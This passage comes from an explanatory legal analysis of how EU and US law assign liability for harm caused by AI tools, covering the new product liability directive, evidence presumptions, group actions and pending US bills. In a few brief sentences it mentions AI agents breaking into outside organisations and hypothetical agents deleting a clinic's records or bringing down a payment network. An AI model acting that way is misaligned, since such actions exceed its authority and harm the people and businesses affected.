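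The developer of the underlying language model is also liable if a defect in the model made the tool defective, unless it proves that the fault lay in the software firm's design or instructions. In an American court, the patient would have to prove the developer's role in the accident. Any liable company can owe her the full amount, even if the doctor should have checked the original record. No contract term can limit what she recovers. She would have to sue the hospital under ordinary German medical law, because it only used the tool.

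### Disclosure and presumptions

Most European countries have nothing like American discovery. A German claimant who wants a document from the other side usually has to specify which one. Article 9 of the directive makes it easier for the patient to get evidence once she has sued. She must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the summary and the original record listing the allergy. The court then orders the firm to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The judge must take trade secrets into account and can restrict their use. The firm can also ask for evidence from her.

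The judge can also require the company to present its evidence in an easily understood form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review of how countries are adopting the rules, explains that a company may have to compile and classify material rather than simply hand over files. It also warns that many member states do not protect a company's communications with its in-house lawyers from disclosure. In those countries, a company might find it harder to withhold safety tests by having in-house lawyers run them.

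Under Article 10, the claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court presumes that the tool was defective if the firm fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the tool did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

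The patient might call the missing allergy an obvious malfunction. The firm would answer that every summary leaves something out and that it had told doctors on the screen to check the record. If she proved a defect, the court would probably presume that it caused her injury, because an allergic reaction is the typical result of an omitted allergy. The firm could still rebut that presumption by showing that the doctor had never opened the summary.

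If, despite disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity, the court must presume whichever of them she cannot prove, as long as she shows that it is likely. According to the recitals, she does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make her case hard to prove. A company can therefore no longer win just because nobody can explain why its model dropped one line from a medical record.

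The word "likely" limits how much this helps. German judges ordinarily need to be convinced of a fact beyond reasonable doubt, which is much stricter than the American test of "more likely than not". The presumption may therefore lower the burden of proof for German claimants to the American standard, but no further. Families who can show only a one in three chance that a chatbot caused a death would probably still lose in both countries.

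| Question in the patient's case | Germany, under the directive | California |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool a product? | Yes | The court must decide |
| How does she get the firm's records? | The judge orders disclosure if her claim is plausible | Broad discovery, usually after a motion to dismiss |
| What if the firm withholds evidence? | The court presumes a defect | The judge can impose sanctions, the harshest usually for deliberate conduct |
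| What if nobody can explain the error? | The court presumes a defect if one is likely | Her experts test the tool, or the jury infers a defect from the accident |
| Who pays her lawyers if she loses? | She does, and she owes the firm's legal costs on a fixed scale | Usually nobody, if they work for a share of the winnings |
| What can she get for pain and suffering? | Rarely more than about €1 million | Whatever a jury awards against the firm, within reason |

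Easier proof may not produce many European lawsuits, for the reasons given in the last two rows. A patient with a good claim still risks having to pay the other side's legal costs, and her lawyers cannot expect damages as large as an American court might award.

### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury, property damage, or the loss of data they do not use for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. This would help a user who became psychotic after months of conversation with a chatbot, but not one who was only distressed. The directive also abolishes the €500 deductible for damaged property (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

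Under the directive's recitals, purely financial loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy do not by themselves create liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. A rejected job applicant has no claim under the directive either.

Other European law gives her some help. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But in 2012 the EU's highest court held that a rejected software developer had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else. Data protection law may be more useful. In 2025 the same court ruled in favour of a customer who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of her credit score. It held that she could demand an explanation, in terms she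 could understand, of how the automated system had used her data.

The directive does not apply to products already on the market before 9 December 2026. People harmed by an older chatbot must rely on the 1985 rules, and developers and users may well disagree about when an updated model becomes a new product. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for models whose behaviour surprises their developers. Member states may restrict it, and Reed Smith expects Finland to keep excluding it entirely.

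By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress, according to Reed Smith. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Januschewsky found that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

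Delay hurts claimants because they generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. If Spain were late, a Spanish judge would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that failed, the injured person might have to sue the Spanish state for the delay.

### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

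In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of these gaps. It would have covered claims that someone's fault had caused harm through an AI system. Both individuals and businesses could have sought whatever damages national law allowed, which in many countries include damages for discrimination and some financial losses.

The proposal would have been most useful before a lawsuit. If a rejected job applicant had plausible grounds for a claim and a company had refused her request for evidence, she could have asked a court to order disclosure about a high-risk system, such as hiring software. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. An applicant could have used this procedure to find out whether she had a case, whereas Article 9 of the product liability rules helps only people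 who have already sued.

The proposal would also have let courts presume part of causation. If the applicant proved that the vendor had carelessly trained its tool on unrepresentative data, and it was reasonably likely that this had affected her score, the court could have presumed that it did. The presumption covered only the link between the company's fault and the system's output. She would still have had to prove that she was rejected because of the score, so the presumption would not have helped much where 200 people had applied for one vacancy.

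The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the member states and the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the withdrawal to the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The dispute returned to the Parliament in October 2026, after AI agents broke into outside organisations. The Socialists wanted to revive the directive, and a Green member called for liability rules that also cover the testing and development of models. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

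Kokalari's answer overlooks the difference between fining a developer and compensating its victims. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, said in an interview in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the Parliament see gaps in the protection of people and businesses when developers' experiments go wrong. Suppose an agent that a developer is testing in California deletes the records of a clinic in Lyon. The new product liability rules would not help the clinic, because it is not a natural person, it uses the data for work, and nobody has put the agent on the market or into service in the EU. The clinic would have to prove fault under French law without any of the new presumptions.

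### Approved organisations in place of a named plaintiff

The EU addresses claims too small to bring alone through its Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023. The directive requires every member state to let approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue for an injunction or compensation on behalf of groups of consumers. To bring a cross-border case, an organisation must be a non-profit that has publicly worked to protect consumers for at least a year, and it must not be influenced by a funder with an interest in the case.

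Letting approved organisations sue on consumers' behalf removes some difficulties that American plaintiffs face. Nobody has to find a named plaintiff whose claim is typical of everyone else's, and an organisation that wants only an injunction does not have to prove that any particular consumer lost something. It also reduces the risk that lawyers will settle for the sake of their fees. But the organisation must raise the money for experts, and it usually has to pay the winner's costs if it loses. Each country decides whether its own residents must opt in to a compensation claim or are included unless they opt out.

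The directive covers breaches of listed EU laws, including those on data protection, product liability and AI. Employment discrimination is not on the list, so Europe's system has no equivalent of *Mobley v. Workday*.

One of the first AI cases under these rules was about Meta's plan to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne for an urgent injunction, but the court refused in May 2025, days before the training was due to start. On a preliminary assessment, it thought that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts and that users who disagreed could object. A Dutch foundation asked another German court for a similar order and lost that August because the judges thought it had waited too long to claim urgency. Neither organisation sought compensation, but the cases show that an organisation can get a ruling on AI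 training within weeks, without first finding a user whom the training had harmed.

The Netherlands goes further than the directive requires. Since 2020, Dutch foundations and associations have been able to claim damages for a whole group under almost any area of law, including discrimination law. If several organisations want to bring the same case, the court chooses one to lead it. Dutch residents belong to the group unless they opt out, while people abroad normally have to opt in. The court also checks who is funding the case and whether the organisation represents the people it claims to speak for.

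This system solves the problem of getting people to join, but differences between them can still prevent a group claim. In 2023 an Amsterdam court refused to let foundations suing TikTok over its users' data seek group compensation for distress, because the judges would have had to assess each person's distress separately. Data protection law creates another difficulty, because it provides for organisations to claim compensation for people who have given them a mandate, and members of an opt-out group have not given one.

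Group claims over data are harder to win in Britain. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked in secret. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that losing control of one's data was not enough for compensation under the law at the time, and that each person would have to show what Google had done with their data and what harm it had caused. A group could still ask for a ruling that Google had broken the law, but funders would make no profit from that stage alone.

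Later claimants tried to avoid that problem by suing for misuse of private information. Andrew Prismall sued Google and its AI subsidiary, DeepMind, on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose records a London hospital trust had shared with DeepMind. The Court of Appeal rejected the case in December 2024 because some patients' records might have contained nothing private enough to support a claim. Competition law is the main exception in Britain, because a special tribunal can hear opt-out claims for breaches of it. Northern Ireland must also adopt the EU's new product liability rules by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so its rules will soon differ from those in the rest of the UK.

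### American proposals that would help plaintiffs

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025). It would let individuals, classes and attorneys general sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or selling an unreasonably dangerous one. It would also classify AI systems as products nationwide.

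The bill defines harm much more broadly than the European directive, including financial and reputational injury, and emotional distress that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. A shop that lost a day's sales because a coding agent brought down a payment network could therefore sue the developer, which the economic loss rule now usually prevents. The bill would also void terms of service that unreasonably limit liability, waive a user's rights or rule out a court or procedure. That wording seems broad enough to defeat many arbitration clauses and class waivers.

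The bill would help plaintiffs less on causation. They would still have to prove that the defect was a proximate cause of the harm. As under existing law, a jury could sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself. Plaintiffs who challenge a design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, which requires expensive experts. California law already favors plaintiffs more. Since 1978, its courts have required the manufacturer to justify a design once the plaintiff shows that it caused the injury. The bill would let states keep stronger protections like this one.

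It would also change whom plaintiffs can sue under the new federal claim. A court would have to dismiss a deployer that had not modified or misused the system, as long as the developer was in the case and could pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would take its place. This would give hospitals and employers some protection while ensuring that victims of a failed start-up still had someone to sue. But Congress cannot remove the constitutional requirement of a concrete injury, so people whose scores never left a company's files still could not sue for damages in federal court.

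Hawley asked why AI deserved different treatment from a defective toy car. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists the bill's supporters, who include child safety groups, the AI company Bria and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which both work on suits against chatbot developers, also support it. The bill would apply to injuries that happened before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this could violate companies' right to due process.

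The bill had not advanced past introduction by late August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Durbin is retiring. In October a House Democrat published another draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

California already has a narrower law, AB 316, in force since January 2026. It stops companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, which would shift the blame to something nobody can sue.

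AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, though courts might have rejected that argument anyway. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for its website chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered it to pay the passenger about C$812. AB 316 still lets defendants argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, so plaintiffs need evidence on both points. If an agent does something its developer never imagined, the foreseeability argument may work nearly as well in court as blaming the AI would have.

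### Federal laws that could override the states

Most injury claims against AI developers arise under state law. Congress can override state law (pre-emption), which could end a claim however strong the evidence is. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the idea has returned in several forms.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The leading developers would also face audits twice a year. Supporters of a national standard argue that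 companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules.

Consumer groups and unions objected to the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators had their own draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and, like the earlier draft, override state AI laws.

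Whether a federal law that limits state regulation also blocks private lawsuits can depend on a few words. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements or prohibitions" about cigarette advertising blocked some smokers' claims for damages, because a duty to pay damages is a kind of requirement. In 2002 it let the husband of a woman killed by a boat's propeller sue the engine's maker, even though federal law barred states from enforcing their own boat safety "law or regulation". The Court read those words to mean statutes and regulations, not ordinary negligence claims, and the federal law also expressly preserved such claims.

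A federal ban on state laws that target AI development would most obviously threaten statutes such as California's SB 53, which private plaintiffs mostly cannot use. Negligence law has a better chance of surviving because it applies to everyone, not just AI developers. But a developer could argue that a verdict against it over how it trained a model regulates AI development just as a statute would. A clause preserving injury claims would avoid years of argument on this point. A federal duty of care could help or hurt plaintiffs. If it replaced state duties and only an agency could enforce it, injured people would depend on that agency's budget and priorities.

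### Immunity in return for disclosure

Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, proposed a different bargain in the *RISE Act of 2025*. A developer would be immune from civil liability for errors its AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the product's training data, tests and limitations. It would also have to publish a model specification, including the hidden instructions the product receives, any "constitution" the developer used in training, and the guidance it gave to the people who rated the model's answers.

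The developer could black out trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to explain the product's known failings to professionals. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering that the product could fail in a serious new way, and could lose its immunity if missing that deadline caused harm.

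Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that professionals should check an AI system's output and stand behind their own advice. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from her office, quotes her as saying that her AI bill does not create "blanket immunity". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, opposes the bill in *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* because it would stop states from enforcing their own rules.

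Under this bargain, the patient with the penicillin allergy could not sue the software firm or the model's developer for a careless omission if both had published their documents. She could still sue the doctor and hospital, but if her care costs $8 million and the doctor's insurance pays $1 million, she depends on the hospital being liable for the other $7 million. The bill's definition of an error includes incomplete output whose harm a reasonable developer could foresee. Those are the errors that a developer is best placed to prevent and that negligence law would normally make it pay for.

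Lummis's argument is stronger for a lawyer who files invented citations than for a doctor in a busy emergency ward, because the lawyer can look up each case in a few minutes. A doctor who has to reread a 300-page record to check a summary gains nothing from the summary, so hospitals will be tempted to let doctors rely on it.

Although the immunity would stop some people from suing developers, the disclosures could help others. The immunity would not cover a claim over a teenager's use of a chatbot at home, and her family could quote the published specification in their complaint without waiting for discovery. Congress could require the same documents without granting immunity, but developers would then have less reason to support the law. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in January,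 and Lummis is leaving the Senate too.
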